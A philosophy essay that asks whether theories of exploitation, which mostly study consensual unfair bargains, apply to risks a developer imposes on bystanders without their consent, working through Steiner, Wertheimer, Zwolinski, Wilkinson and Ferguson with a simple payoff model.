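# Whether exploitation theory applies to risks imposed without consent

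## What do exploitation and risk imposition mean?

In moral and political philosophy, exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own benefit. The standard examples come from work and trade, such as an employer who pays a desperate worker very little. In most of these examples, both sides agree to the deal and gain from it. Philosophers have recently concentrated on such deals and asked how they can still wrong the weaker party.

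People who impose risks on others often make no deal with them. When a company builds a gas terminal, the families who live nearby face some chance of dying in an explosion, whether or not they agreed to it. A company whose AI systems might cause a catastrophe imposes risk in the same way on a far larger scale. Such companies profit from endangering people, which many would call exploitation in everyday speech, but there is no bargain to evaluate with a theory of unfair bargains. Whether that theory covers the people in danger, and whether it begins to cover them once the company shares its profits with them, depends a good deal on what "exploitation" and "risk imposition" mean.

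### Exploitation

Taking advantage of a weakness is not always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) gives the example of a chess player who exploits a gap in an opponent's defence. Philosophers are interested in unfair advantage-taking, and most agree on little beyond that. An earlier version of the entry collects sixteen definitions of exploitation. Some require harm to the victim, and some require force. Joel Feinberg's requires neither, and allows that the victim may have consented freely.

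Most philosophers agree that exploitation must benefit the exploiter in some way. An employer who turns an applicant away because of her race wrongs her but gains nothing from her, so it would be odd to call this exploitation. Medical students who endure insults from senior staff are abused, whereas interns who work long hours for low pay are better described as exploited, because the hospital or its patients benefit from their work. The exploiter doesn't have to come out ahead in the end, though. On the revised entry's account, someone who extracts an unfair benefit and then runs into unforeseen costs has still exploited the other party.

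Transactional exploitation happens in a particular dealing between identifiable parties, such as a sweatshop and its workers. Structural exploitation is a feature of a social system whose rules favour one group at another's expense, which is how Marx saw capitalism. The same case can be described in both ways. Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, describe a newly arrived migrant who accepts hard, badly paid domestic work from an elderly man because she has no better way to pay for rent and food. On a transactional view, the fault lies in how the man treats her, while on a structural view it lies in the inequalities that leave unemployed migrant women open to such offers. Complaints about imposed risk usually take the transactional form, since they concern a particular party who created the danger and the people who have to live with it.

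Exploitation can be harmful or mutually beneficial. Harmful exploitation, such as slavery, leaves the victim worse off than if the two parties had never dealt with each other. Mutually beneficial exploitation leaves both better off but divides the gain unfairly. In Malmqvist and Szigeti's case, the migrant gains from the job and understands the terms, and the man neither threatens her nor lies to her. If he wrongs her, he must do so in some way other than by harming, deceiving or coercing her.

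That puzzle explains why theorists test their accounts of exploitation on deals that somebody accepted. Harmful exploitation needs less explaining, because the harm, or the fraud or coercion that usually comes with it, already accounts for the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such cases are "likely to be non-consensual". Vrousalis works from a case called Pit, which ends with B signing a contract with A, and holds that if this is not exploitation, nothing is. Ferguson's *Exploitation's grounding problem* argues against standard accounts, which it describes as locating the wrong in A's taking a greater share of the interaction's benefits than A ought to take. Theorists who focus on how benefits are shared have had less occasion to consider people whose consent nobody sought, and philosophers still dispute whether exploitation requires an exchange at all.

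### A bottle of water in the desert

A hiker is lost in the desert and close to dying of thirst. A stranger with water to spare offers her a bottle for $1,000, and she buys it and survives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a plain case of taking unfair advantage, and also as a deal that helps the buyer. Both can be true because each judgment uses a different baseline, the situation with which her outcome is compared. She gained enormously relative to a baseline of no transaction, since she would have died without the water, but she lost $995 relative to a baseline of a fair transaction at, say, $5.

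The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text gives a less dramatic example with the same structure. After an unexpected blizzard, a hardware store raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A customer to whom a shovel is now worth more than $30 benefits from buying one, but ends up $15 poorer than if she had paid the normal price. Even if we called that $15 a harm and the case harmful exploitation, we would still have to distinguish buyers who are worse off only compared with paying a fair price from people who would have been better off with no transaction at all.

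It is harder to say what makes a price unfair, but the terms "reservation price" and "surplus" help. A seller's reservation price is the least she would accept, and a buyer's is the most he would pay. If the owner of an old television would sell it for as little as $50 and a buyer would pay up to $100, any price in between benefits both. Their total gain, the surplus, is $50, and a price of $75 splits it equally.

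Judging fairness by whether the surplus is split equally gives an absurd result in the desert case. Suppose the hiker values her life at $1 million and the bottle is worth almost nothing to the stranger. The sale then creates a surplus of about $1 million, of which the stranger takes $1,000, or 0.1 per cent, and the hiker gets the rest. If exploiting someone meant taking the larger share, the hiker would be exploiting the stranger. The stranger has power over her partly because the stranger would give up only $1,000 by walking away, while she would lose her life.

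The question is then how much each party ought to gain, and there is no agreed method for working that out. One candidate for the fair price is what the goods would fetch in a competitive market with well-informed buyers and sellers. Even without a theory of the fair price, the hiker's power to refuse protects her against a loss, as long as she judges her own interests correctly. The stranger cannot charge her more than the water is worth to her, which is her reservation price, but a price below that may still be unfair.

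### Risks that people accept and risks that others impose

In technical work, "risk" most often means an expectation value, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by some measure of its severity. On this measure, a 2 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing $100 are both risks of $20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and lists it as one of five common meanings.

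The figure does not show who chose the risk. The same entry compares throwing a brick from a high building at a person with throwing one down without first checking whether anybody is below. Multiplying probabilities by severities does not obviously capture the moral difference between those acts, and consent raises a similar difficulty. According to the entry, an adequate ethics of risk must therefore distinguish between risks a person takes voluntarily, risks others impose on her that she accepts, and risks others impose on her that she does not accept. Placani and Broadhead report in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that psychologists, social scientists and moral theorists often include choice in their conceptions of risk, alongside probability and severity.

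An imposed risk, in the narrow sense relevant to exploitation, is a chance of harm that one party's activity creates for other people (the exposed) who have not agreed to bear it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from a liquefied natural gas facility, which tends to fall on people involuntarily, with the danger from eating saturated fat, which people more or less choose.

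A construction worker who takes a dangerous job for the higher pay has accepted its risk, unlike the neighbours of a gas plant. Economists use such wage differences to estimate how much people want in return for bearing a small additional chance of death, and regulators have applied the estimates to pollution and other environmental hazards. *Valuing Risk Reductions* discusses a US bill that would have stopped this because its drafters saw "a great difference" between accepting a risk voluntarily and having one imposed. Their objection is reasonable as far as it goes, since workers' choices show that the pay was enough for them and there is no such evidence about a plant's neighbours.

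A person accepts a risk only if she validly consents to it, which means her agreement is free and informed enough to change what others may do to her. If a car dealer winds an odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000 and a customer then buys the car, the customer has agreed to the sale but has not validly consented to it. Similarly, a worker whose employer hides the danger of the job has not accepted that danger.

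Consent can also be missing because no one asked for it. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text calls exploitation "nonconsensual" only when A works against B's will, by threats or deception, and "nonvolitional" when B's will plays no part. A thief who takes a purse from a sleeping woman, for example, neither threatens nor deceives her. Many imposed risks resemble the theft in this one respect. The people exposed may not know that the risk exists, and the party who creates it does not need them to do anything.

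### The developer and the bystander

In a simple case, developer D carries on an activity that is worth 100 to D and gives bystander B an expected loss of 20. B does nothing that endangers D in return, whereas two drivers on the same road endanger each other. D may or may not pay B, but in every version of the case D acts without asking her.

Suppose that B is risk-neutral, so she values a gamble at its expected value. Her reservation price for bearing the risk is then 20. If she and D had bargained, any payment between 20 and 100 would have left both better off, and they would have had a surplus of 80 (100 minus 20) to divide. D's payment determines how that surplus is divided.

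| D pays B | D ends at | B ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | −20 |
| 20 | +80 | 0 |
| 25 | +75 | +5 |
| 60 | +40 | +40 |

A payment of 20 fully compensates B, leaving her as well off as if D had never acted. Any payment above 20 also gives her part of the gain from the activity that endangers her, which is what benefit-sharing means here. A payment of 60 splits the surplus equally, but the desert case is a reason not to assume that an equal split is fair.

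The figures for B describe her position ex ante, before anyone knows how the risk turns out. Ex post, once the outcome is known, she will not be at +5 or −20. In the version in which she faces a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and D pays her 25, she will most probably end at +25, but if the harm occurs she will end at −975. The +5 is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

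Risk neutrality is a simplifying assumption that many people do not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who values an even chance of winning €100 at only €30, when a risk-neutral person would value it at €50. If B is similarly cautious, she might want 30 to accept D's risk, and a payment of 25 would leave her worse off by her own valuation. In a bargain she would say so. D never asks, so D has to guess her reservation price, and may guess too low without a refusal to reveal the mistake.

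### Consent and net effect

From here on, it matters whether the people exposed to a risk consented to it and whether they gained or lost overall, counting the payment as well as the danger. We ordinarily judge bargains by their overall effect. A worker who would rather be at home is not harmed by taking a job if the wages are worth more to her than the lost leisure. Combining consent or its absence with overall gain or loss gives four possibilities.

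| | Net gain | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | The hiker buys water for $1,000; a worker takes a dangerous job for more than her reservation price | A volunteer knowingly takes on a danger for less than her reservation price, as a favour |
| **No consent** | D imposes the risk on B and pays 25 or 60 | D imposes the risk on B and pays nothing |

Full compensation is a borderline case between the columns. So is Feinberg's example of a driver who finds the way through dense fog by following the taillights of the car in front, which leaves that car's driver no worse off.

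The table does not show which cases are exploitation. If Zwolinski (2018) is right in *Exploitation and Consent* that defects in consent are neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, consent alone cannot settle the question. Theorists have focused mostly on gain with consent and have treated loss without consent as the easy case. Gain without consent seems to have received the least discussion. An article from the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, gives an example while explaining the philosopher Wilkinson's view of exploitation. Paula wakes to learn that the government has picked her at random to receive more than €1 billion. She may spend it however she likes, but she cannot refuse it. The important differences from B's case are that Paula bears no danger in exchange for the money and the government does not profit by giving it to her.

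This combination rarely arises in everyday trade, because someone with a good offer can simply make it. It becomes likely when many people are exposed to a risk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a rule that nobody may impose a risk without everyone's actual agreement would give each resident of a town a veto over anyone else who wants to drive there. Sending money to a million people is much easier than getting them all to agree, so a developer who wants to do right by the people exposed may pay them without asking. Raising the payment from 0 to 25 moves B from a net loss to a net gain, but she stays in the bottom row of the table however large the payment is.

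## Does exploitation require a voluntary exchange?

Developer D exposes bystander B to a risk without asking for or getting her consent. If exploitation happens only in exchanges, D does not exploit B, because she never agreed to one. Other philosophers hold that B's lack of consent is instead part of what would make D an exploiter, and some think that consent does not determine whether D exploits her.

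### Exchange, gift and robbery

The philosopher Hillel Steiner defends a strict version of the exchange requirement. On his view, exploitation is a transaction in which goods or services pass in both directions, as when a worker supplies labour and an employer supplies wages. Gifts and robberies cannot be exploitation because goods or services pass in only one direction.

A very unequal exchange may involve no injustice. Someone who volunteers at a charity for a week might receive a cheap pen as thanks. Both she and the charity want the pen to be worth less than her work, since otherwise she would not be giving anything away. Steiner sets aside such exchanges and looks for injustice in those where neither party intends to give a gift.

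Steiner also separates exploitation from robbery by asking what the victim owned. Robbery is unjust simply because the robber takes what belongs to someone else. An underpaid worker never owned the extra wages that a fairer employer would have paid her, so Steiner locates the injustice in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that A exploits B when a prior injustice causes A to gain more from their dealing, and B to gain less, than they otherwise would have. Suppose a worker would have earned $5 an hour but accepts $2 because someone has unjustly shut her out of other jobs. On this view, her employer exploits her, even if a third party shut her out. If she earns $2 merely because few people want her skills, her employer does not exploit her, however much more it could afford to pay.

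B's case fits this account badly. When D pays nothing, no goods or services pass between them. D's gain of 100 comes from customers or others who value what D produces, and D does not receive the 20 that B loses. When D pays 25, B receives money but does not obviously give D anything in return. Bearing the risk could be called a service, but B does not provide it voluntarily, and Steiner developed his account to show how voluntary exchanges can be unjust. D's act looks more like robbery on this scheme, provided B has a right not to be put in danger.

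The answer changes if D later offers B a settlement. Suppose the risk has left B 20 worse off in expectation, and D offers her 5 to give up any claim against him. If she cannot afford to sue, she does better by signing, because she ends at −15 instead of −20. She and D have now made an exchange, and she gets poor terms because D endangered her first. If endangering her was unjust, D exploits her in Steiner's sense. If D offers nothing, she stays at −20 and he does not exploit her. Steiner's definition also excludes robbery, and neither exclusion is a flaw. But D cannot defend his conduct by showing that it isn't exploitation in Steiner's sense, since he may have done something worse.

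Critics have mostly attacked Steiner's condition that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. Zwolinski describes a traveller who strands herself in the desert through poor planning and a rescuer who demands everything she owns. Nobody wronged her before the rescuer arrived, but the demand still seems exploitative. In another of his cases, an arsonist burns down a house and a contractor rebuilds it at the normal price, profiting from an injustice without exploiting the owner. Steiner's defenders could reply that the fire brought the contractor a customer without raising the price.

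The stranded traveller is a harder case for them. They could widen "injustice" to include refusing to help people who suffer bad luck. That would cover someone who falls overboard by accident, but less easily someone who jumps into the sea and regrets it. Or they could accept that rescuers may profit from trouble people bring on themselves. If rescuers always had to charge little, people could take careless risks and leave their rescuers with part of the cost. Robert Goodin rejects the whole approach. He thinks exploitation means seeking advantage over vulnerable people when one should be protecting them, whatever made them vulnerable.

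This dispute matters less for B than for the traveller. B did nothing careless, and D put her in danger. Her case falls outside Steiner's account because it involves no exchange, whichever side is right about the past.

### Why theorists study bargains

Alan Wertheimer concentrated on deals that both parties accept and gain from, but he did not limit his definition of exploitation to them. For him, taking unfair advantage of someone is exploitation, whether or not it harms them. He favoured judging prices by the competitive-market standard, provided that neither party is under undue pressure. He thought a price that meets this standard could be non-exploitative even if it might not be just in every respect.

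Wertheimer studied bargains because harmful cases need less explaining. In their earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he and Zwolinski point out that when a deal benefits both parties and both accept it, it is hard to say what is wrong with it and even harder to say why the state might forbid it.

Philosophers have formulated this difficulty as the non-worseness claim. Under this claim, if A is entitled not to deal with B, then dealing with her cannot be morally worse than leaving her alone, so long as both gain, both consent, and nobody else is made worse off. For example, a trader might sell generators at inflated prices after a hurricane. We would not usually blame people who stayed at home and sold nothing, and the trader's customers prefer an expensive generator to none, so it is not obvious how the trader can be doing something worse than the people at home. Most exploitation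 theorists suspect that the claim is false, and they try to show why in much of their work.

D's conduct does not raise this puzzle. B loses if D pays nothing. If D pays 25, B gains in expectation but has not consented, and the claim excludes outside costs such as a danger to bystanders. Nobody needs a theory to explain how endangering B could be worse than leaving her alone. The scarcity of work on cases like hers may therefore show only that they seemed easy, not that theorists judged them not to be exploitation.

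Wertheimer and Zwolinski do not rule out such cases. They allow that A's gain can be unfair because it is too large compared with B's, or because A should not have gained from the act at all, for instance when the act harms B. If D pays nothing and has no justification for endangering her, all of D's 100 is unfair for the second reason, even though there was no bargain in which to compare their shares.

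### Defective consent

Marxists and libertarians have often agreed that a truly voluntary deal cannot be exploitative, but they disagree about how freely workers take their jobs. Marxists argue that capitalists exploit workers because workers have no other way to live and so do not really choose their jobs. Libertarians answer that no one coerces the workers, so no one exploits them.

Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, discusses wealthy couples who pay women in poorer countries to carry their children. He identifies two components of an exploitative arrangement: the exploited person gets an unfairly low benefit, risks getting one, or bears an unfairly heavy burden, and her consent is defective or invalid.

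Wilkinson supports the consent condition with the example of a car sale. A seller asks £10,000, close to the market price, and accepts £3,000. If the seller wants to do the buyer a favour, or is rich and cannot be bothered to haggle, he has made a poor deal but the buyer has not exploited him. If he accepts because the buyer lied to him or the buyer's brother threatened him, the sale does look exploitative, and his consent is invalid. Wilkinson concludes that in nearly all cases, our reasons for calling a deal exploitative are also reasons to doubt that the consent is valid.

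The IEET article on his view considers each condition without the other. Paula cannot refuse the government's €1 billion lottery prize, so she has not consented, but she benefits enormously and hardly seems exploited. John, who is moving abroad, sells €1,500 worth of furniture to a friend for €150, knowing he could get more. The price is unfairly low, but he accepts it freely, and the friend does not seem to exploit him.

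Paula's case shows that a lack of consent is not enough for exploitation. Her case would be closer to B's if the government were about to store explosives under her street at a large profit, and the €1 billion were her payment for living above them. She might still be far better off, even counting the danger, but it would no longer be obvious that nobody was taking advantage of her.

Wilkinson's condition for exploitation is "defective" consent, and his examples involve people who said yes under pressure or without understanding. It is less clear whether the condition covers someone like B, who never agreed to anything. The IEET article restates it as absent or invalid consent, which plainly includes B. This seems the better reading, because it would be strange if D exploited B by forcing her to sign a form but not by ignoring her altogether. On this reading, D exploits B by paying nothing,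 since she bears an unfair cost that she never accepted. If D pays 25 or 60, she still has not consented, so whether D exploits her depends on whether the payment is fair.

Taken literally, the two conditions cover too much. The IEET article asks whether a boss who deliberately holds a cook's finger against a hot stove exploits her or simply assaults her. The cook suffers serious harm without consenting, so she meets both conditions, but the boss gains nothing. Wilkinson does not claim to offer a complete theory, and he says he means exploitation in the sense of taking unfair advantage. Requiring the exploiter to gain would exclude the boss but not D.

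The conditions also leave out the familiar case of the hiker in the desert who pays a stranger $1,000 for water. Wilkinson argues that having only one acceptable option does not invalidate consent. A patient who will die within 24 hours without surgery can still validly agree to the operation. By the same reasoning, the hiker's agreement is valid, since bad luck left her with no alternative, and the stranger would not be exploiting her. Wilkinson accepts a similar conclusion about a nurse who knowingly takes an underpaid job in a town with one hospital. He thinks the hospital may treat her unfairly, but that this is a separate complaint.

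Wilkinson reaches a different conclusion when other people's wrongdoing has narrowed someone's options. If an assailant threatens to kill you unless you donate a kidney to his sister, your consent is invalid even if the surgeon doesn't know about the threat. Wilkinson thinks governments may similarly compromise the consent of some poor surrogates by knowingly leaving them without decent alternatives. His argument about consent brings him close to Steiner's condition about prior injustice.

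Zwolinski rejects the consent condition altogether. He defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability or weakness, and argues that this can happen in an exchange with no defect in consent. He adds that coercion or ignorance does not always make an interaction exploitative. Such defects may still affect how serious the wrong is and whether others should prevent it.

If Wilkinson treated the hiker as he treats the nurse, he could agree with Zwolinski that the stranger charges her an unfair price, and they would disagree mostly about whether to call this exploitation. Ferguson disagrees with both more deeply, because he argues that many standard cases of exploitation are not wrong at all if the consent is valid. None of this helps D, because B did not consent. For Zwolinski, B's lack of consent could make D's conduct worse without making it exploitative, and we would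 still have to ask whether B was vulnerable and whether D took unfair advantage of her vulnerability.

### Gaining at another person's expense

Several broader definitions require no exchange. Joel Feinberg defines exploitation as turning some characteristic of another person to one's own advantage. If A sells photographs of B without her knowledge, he exploits her in this sense, even though she does nothing and may lose nothing.

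Allen Buchanan's definition is also broad, but it requires harm. He defines exploiting a person as the "harmful, merely instrumental utilization of him or his capacities" for one's own ends. He allows that two affluent bankers could exploit each other in a business deal. Wertheimer and Zwolinski object that each banker can consent to what the other does, so neither treats the other as a mere means the way a fraudster does. They add that even if being used counts as a harm in itself, we still have to distinguish people who suffer some further loss from those who don't.

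B's case is hard to fit under either definition. Feinberg and Buchanan do not require an exchange or B's consent, but they seem to require D to use her. The photographer profits from B's appearance, and a driver who follows her taillights through fog profits from them. But D does not seem to profit from anything about B, who only lives close enough for an explosion to reach her.

In *Exploitation without Exchange*, Hartsock and Roark (2019) argue that exploitation does not require interaction either. They consider a consumer who buys a cheap shirt that someone made in near slave-like conditions. The consumer and the worker may live far apart and never deal with each other. Hartsock and Roark argue that the consumer still exploits the worker, because she benefits from the low price at the expense of the worker's dignity. They treat this as a wrong that one person does to another, whereas a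 structural theory would treat it as a feature of global capitalism.

This definition could cover B quite easily. Suppose D could remove the danger by spending 30 on safety equipment and chooses not to. Then 30 of D's gain of 100 comes from leaving B exposed, and D seems to gain that 30 at her expense. This is harder to say once D pays her 25, because she then expects to be better off than if D had never acted. She would still lose out compared with a fair payment, if the fair payment is higher than 25.

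D's customers would be exploiters too. If D saves money on safety and passes some of the savings on through lower prices, everyone who buys from D benefits at B's expense in much the same way as the consumer with the shirt. Hartsock and Roark would presumably accept this, since they aim to show that consumers can exploit people they never meet. Others may think it counts too many people as exploiters, especially if the customers know nothing about the danger.

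Jon Elster raises a further problem with an example of two equally large groups with equal assets, each of which produces everything it needs and never trades with the other. One group follows a puritan religion and works long hours, but only while its members can watch their lazy neighbours and feel sure that they are damned. The neighbours work little because they find the puritans' way of life repellent and wrongly think the long hours are the cause. The puritans produce more because the other group is there, and the other group would be better off without them. But it would be odd to say that the puritans exploit anybody.

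Philosophers use this example mainly against John Roemer, who held, roughly, that a group is exploited if it would gain and the rest of society would lose if it withdrew with its share of the assets. The example is also a problem for Hartsock and Roark unless they can explain what "at the expense of" means beyond a gain for one side and a connected loss for the other. The obvious difference is that someone mistreats the worker who makes the shirt, but nobody mistreats the lazy group. If that difference is what matters, D gains at B's expense in the relevant sense only if it was wrong to endanger her.

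### A truth about exploitation or a choice of subject?

Some narrow definitions do not rule out exploitation without exchange, because they were meant to describe only exchanges. In the list of sixteen definitions in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text, Andrew Levine defines "an exploitative exchange", and Barrington Moore explains when exploitation forms part of an exchange of goods and services.

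Steiner does make the stronger claim, but his purpose helps explain it. He was answering people who thought that liberals, and especially libertarians, could not recognise injustice in any voluntary exchange. To refute them, he needed examples of unjust voluntary exchanges, which an account limited to coercion could not have provided.

A definition can also rule out possible cases of exploitation without moral argument. Some economists define exploitation as paying less for labour, or for anything else used in production, than the value that an additional unit of it adds. Exploitation is then impossible under perfect competition. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that whether competitive markets can exploit people should depend on moral argument, not on a definition. The same objection applies to the exchange requirement. If D does not exploit B, we should be able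 to find the reason in what D did to her, not in a rule that exploiters must trade.

Wilkinson comes closer to providing such a reason, because he compares cases to find what separates the exploitative ones. His comparisons suggest that consent matters when someone accepts a bad offer, but not that exploitation requires an offer. On the natural reading of his conditions, D exploits B without making an offer.

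Slavery is the most serious counterexample to the requirement of a voluntary exchange. Philosophers with very different views treat it as a clear case of exploitation. Slave owners usually supply food and shelter, so there may be an exchange of sorts, but the slaves do not enter it voluntarily. Defenders of the requirement could say that slavery is theft of a person's labour and only loosely called exploitation. Their theory would then leave out one of the clearest examples of exploitation. It seems more reasonable to say that definitions requiring a voluntary exchange describe one kind of exploitation, the kind that theorists found most puzzling.

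This dispute may be only about a word. Wertheimer and Zwolinski consider a similar suggestion, that we should reserve "exploitation" for harmful cases, and reply that this would change nothing of substance, because we would still have to ask whether some mutually beneficial deals are wrong, and why. Similarly, if we used the word only for exchanges, we would still have to ask whether D's profit gives B a further complaint, besides the one she has about the danger.

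We can test this by comparing D with a hobbyist whose experiments earn nothing but expose B to the same expected loss of 20. B can object equally to the danger in both cases, but she might add that D is getting rich by endangering her and should at least give her some of the money. If this extra complaint is sound, harm alone does not fully explain what is wrong with D's conduct. The current encyclopedia entry describes harmful, nonconsensual exploitation as relatively unproblematic, whatever importance A's gain may add to B's harm, and does not say how much that is.

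### Is every profitable wrong exploitation?

If exploitation needs neither an exchange nor consent, the term may cover far too much. A burglar gains at the homeowner's expense, an embezzler at the employer's and a hired killer at the victim's. These wrongs already have names, and calling them all exploitation as well seems to add nothing. The IEET article warns that different wrongs may call for different responses, which is a reason not to group them under one label.

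One objection to a broad definition of exploitation is that it would count every profitable theft as exploitation. One reply is that an act can be wrong in several ways. A slave owner both oppresses and exploits, and neither description makes the other redundant. Wertheimer and Zwolinski discuss stealing a purse from a sleeping woman among cases of alleged exploitation, even though it is obviously theft. But this shows only that a theft can also be exploitation, not that every profitable theft is.

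Ferguson has a related worry about theories that equate exploitation with unfair transactions. He thinks unfair transactions are everywhere, and we often cannot tell which side is getting too much, so it would be inappropriate to blame either party, whereas exploiters normally deserve blame. He therefore adds a second condition, that the exploiter believes, or ought to believe, that the gains wrong the other person. This would excuse a customer who cannot know that D's low prices depend on endangering B. The definition would still cover burglars, who generally know they are wronging people, and it would still cover D if D knows about the danger and has no good reason to think it acceptable.

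A more promising answer is to require a particular connection between the exploiter's gain and the victim. Vrousalis requires the exploiter to get the victim to do something by giving her his power over her as a reason. That would exclude most burglars, but it would also exclude D, who does not need B to do anything. Zwolinski requires only that the exploiter take unfair advantage of a vulnerability or weakness. A burglar who chooses houses at random does not necessarily exploit anyone in this sense, but one who chooses an elderly woman's house because she is deaf and will not hear him takes advantage of her deafness.

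One developer might build a gas terminal beside a poor neighbourhood because the residents cannot afford lawyers, which lets the developer save money on safety. Another might build an equally dangerous terminal at the only harbour deep enough for its ships, and would have built it there whoever lived nearby. Both profit while endangering people who never consented, but only the first clearly profits from the residents' weakness. Whether the second exploits the residents depends on whether a developer can take advantage of people whose presence makes no difference to its profits.

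## What happens to a complaint of unfair shares when nobody consented?

A worker who says her employer exploits her is usually complaining that his share of what they produce is too large and hers is too small. B could say something similar about D, who gains 100 from an activity that endangers her and pays her 25 or nothing. Ferguson argues that the worker has no such complaint if she validly consented to her wage. B consented to nothing, so Ferguson's argument might seem not to affect her complaint. But she might also have no complaint about shares at all, since she and D never made a deal that could have been unfair.

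### Ferguson's argument

Ferguson published *Exploitation's grounding problem* online in 2024 and in print in 2025. In it he grants that unfair division is a wrong of a kind, but argues as follows:

1. It is pro tanto wrong to deal with someone on unfair terms, which means that the unfairness counts against the deal but something else may outweigh or cancel it.
2. If she validly consents to the terms, her consent cancels this wrong.
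3. So unfair terms wrong her only if her consent is invalid.

Ferguson assumes the first premise and lets readers supply their own theory of fair terms. He takes no view on whether consent removes other wrongs, such as trading in things that nobody should sell. He devotes most of his effort to the second premise.

Ferguson compares low pay with gifts to argue that a worker's consent can make an unfair division of the gains acceptable. People may work for nothing, and they may work for a fair wage. If a worker's consent makes it acceptable for someone else to take all the gain from her labour, he thinks, it should also make it acceptable for that person to take most of it. He once had an old smartwatch that would have sold online for about $75, which he takes to be a fair price. He considered selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it away at his partner's suggestion. He thinks he could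 have chosen any of those prices because the watch was his, and he sees no reason why labour should be different.

An objector could use a distinction of Steiner's to reply that a $20 sale to a neighbour is partly a gift, because Ferguson would have turned down a higher price, whereas an underpaid worker would gladly accept more. Ferguson answers that the owner decides whether he is making a gift or a sale, so his choice already affects whether $20 is acceptable. He adds that a buyer often cannot know what the seller would have preferred. If that preference mattered, a buyer could wrong a seller by bad luck, on terms the seller had willingly accepted. This seems right about the neighbour, who cannot know what Ferguson would have preferred, but it is less persuasive about a factory owner, who knows that his workers are not giving him a gift.

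Ferguson also compares unfair deals with purchases that tend to leave the buyer worse off, such as cigarettes, lottery tickets and risky investments. We generally think a buyer who understands what she is doing has given up any complaint about the resulting losses. If consent can remove her complaint about a purchase that harms her, it should also be able to remove her complaint about an underpaid job that benefits her. Ferguson does not claim that consent excuses harmful exploitation in general, a claim he thinks becomes more controversial as the harm grows. The comparison does not apply to people who bear a risk without choosing it. For example, a colleague who breathes a smoker's secondhand smoke has not given up her complaint about lung cancer, even if the smoker has.

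Whether a right to fair terms can be unwaivable depends on the theory of rights. Under the will theory it cannot, because having a right includes the power to insist on it or waive it. Under the interest theory, rights protect people's interests, and a right that a worker cannot waive might protect her better, as with a minimum wage. Ferguson objects that an unfair job still serves her interests better than no job. If her interests were weighty enough to give her a right against the unfair job, they should also give her a right to some job. Employers would then have to hire people whenever both sides would gain, and few people believe they have that duty.

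### Fraud, pressure and coercion

Even if valid consent cancels unfairness, most real exploiters might still be doing wrong because the consent they get is invalid. The easiest case is fraud. A worker whose employer lied about the job has not validly consented, so the unfairness of her wage still counts against him. But Ferguson thinks the lie is the more basic wrong, because the worker would have no complaint about the wage if she had known the truth and still agreed, and because the employer got her to work for so little by lying.

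Pressure invalidates consent when it causes mistakes. Someone with a new PhD and two job offers has to make an important decision within weeks, but can still make it properly. A car salesman interferes with a customer's decision if he hurries her so that she misses the bad terms. Ferguson doubts that such mistakes explain what is wrong with sweatshops, because people in desperate circumstances tend to know exactly which of their options is best.

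Ferguson finds coercion a more promising explanation. On the account he adopts, A coerces B when he gets her to do something by credibly threatening to do something morally impermissible. A rescuer who says he will let a drowning woman die unless she pays a fortune coerces her, at least if he has a duty to save her. An employer who says he will not hire a woman unless she accepts a low wage coerces her only if he has a duty to hire her, and usually he has none. Ferguson concludes that some sweatshop workers, and probably many, validly consent, and that their employers do not wrong them by paying unfair wages.

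One could argue that employers have a duty to hire, which would make more of these threats coercive. Ferguson replies with Vrousalis's Pit case, in which B will die unless A pulls her out. A does wrong by demanding an exploitative price for the rescue, but he does something worse by walking off without making an offer. If employers were in A's position, companies that never open a factory in a poor country would be behaving worse than those that run sweatshops there.

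Unfairness alone does not invalidate consent. Ferguson imagines a tenured academic who takes an underpaid second job to pay for her photography hobby. She knows the terms and could easily do without the money, so the low wage does not seem to make her choice less voluntary.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Ferguson yet, but other philosophers defend views that conflict with his. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025), in *Exploatering och social underordning*, define exploitation as drawing an excessive benefit from someone who cannot reasonably refuse. They argue that it wrongs her even if she gains and agrees, because it treats her as a social inferior. A woman who takes gruelling factory work to feed herself pursues her own goal, but only as far as this serves the owner's profit. Ferguson (2026), in *What exploitation is*, reports that the word's ordinary meaning also combines unequal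 outcomes with imbalances of power. This is compatible with his earlier argument, which was about what makes exploitation wrong, not what the word means.

B does not have to take sides in this dispute, because she never consented. Consent would have cancelled her complaint if Ferguson is right, but not if Malmqvist and Szigeti are. She still needs a reason to think that D's payment can be unfair to her in the way that a wage can.

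### Is B a party or an outsider?

Ferguson's treatment of fraud suggests such a reason. When an employer deceives a worker, nothing cancels the unfairness of her wage, so she can complain about the wage as well as the lie. D deceived nobody, but his failure to ask B had much the same effects. B waived nothing, and D could pay 25 without finding out whether she would have held out for more. B can then complain about the money as well as the danger.

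But Ferguson's first premise concerns the terms of a deal, and D's deals are with his customers. Ferguson discusses outsiders when he compares his argument with one by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined basketball fans freely paying to watch Wilt Chamberlain, and argued that a state could not prevent the resulting inequality without intolerable restrictions on freedom. Critics answer that Chamberlain's fortune might give him too much power over everyone else. Ferguson points out that these critics are not accusing Chamberlain of wronging his fans. Harm to outsiders can make a deal wrong overall, but then the harm explains the wrong, rather than any unfairness between buyer and seller. By the same reasoning, D and his customers may divide their gains fairly while B, who is outside the deal, has a complaint about the danger but not about the division.

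Ferguson's brief remark about slavery suggests the same conclusion. Where workers never agreed to anything, he describes the wrong as theft of their labour and does not discuss the terms. He might likewise say that D simply takes B's safety. But he wrote the passage on outsiders to separate his argument from Nozick's, and he meant people who have no dealings with the buyer or seller. B receives a cheque from D, so she differs at least a little from the people in Nozick's example who never went to a basketball game.

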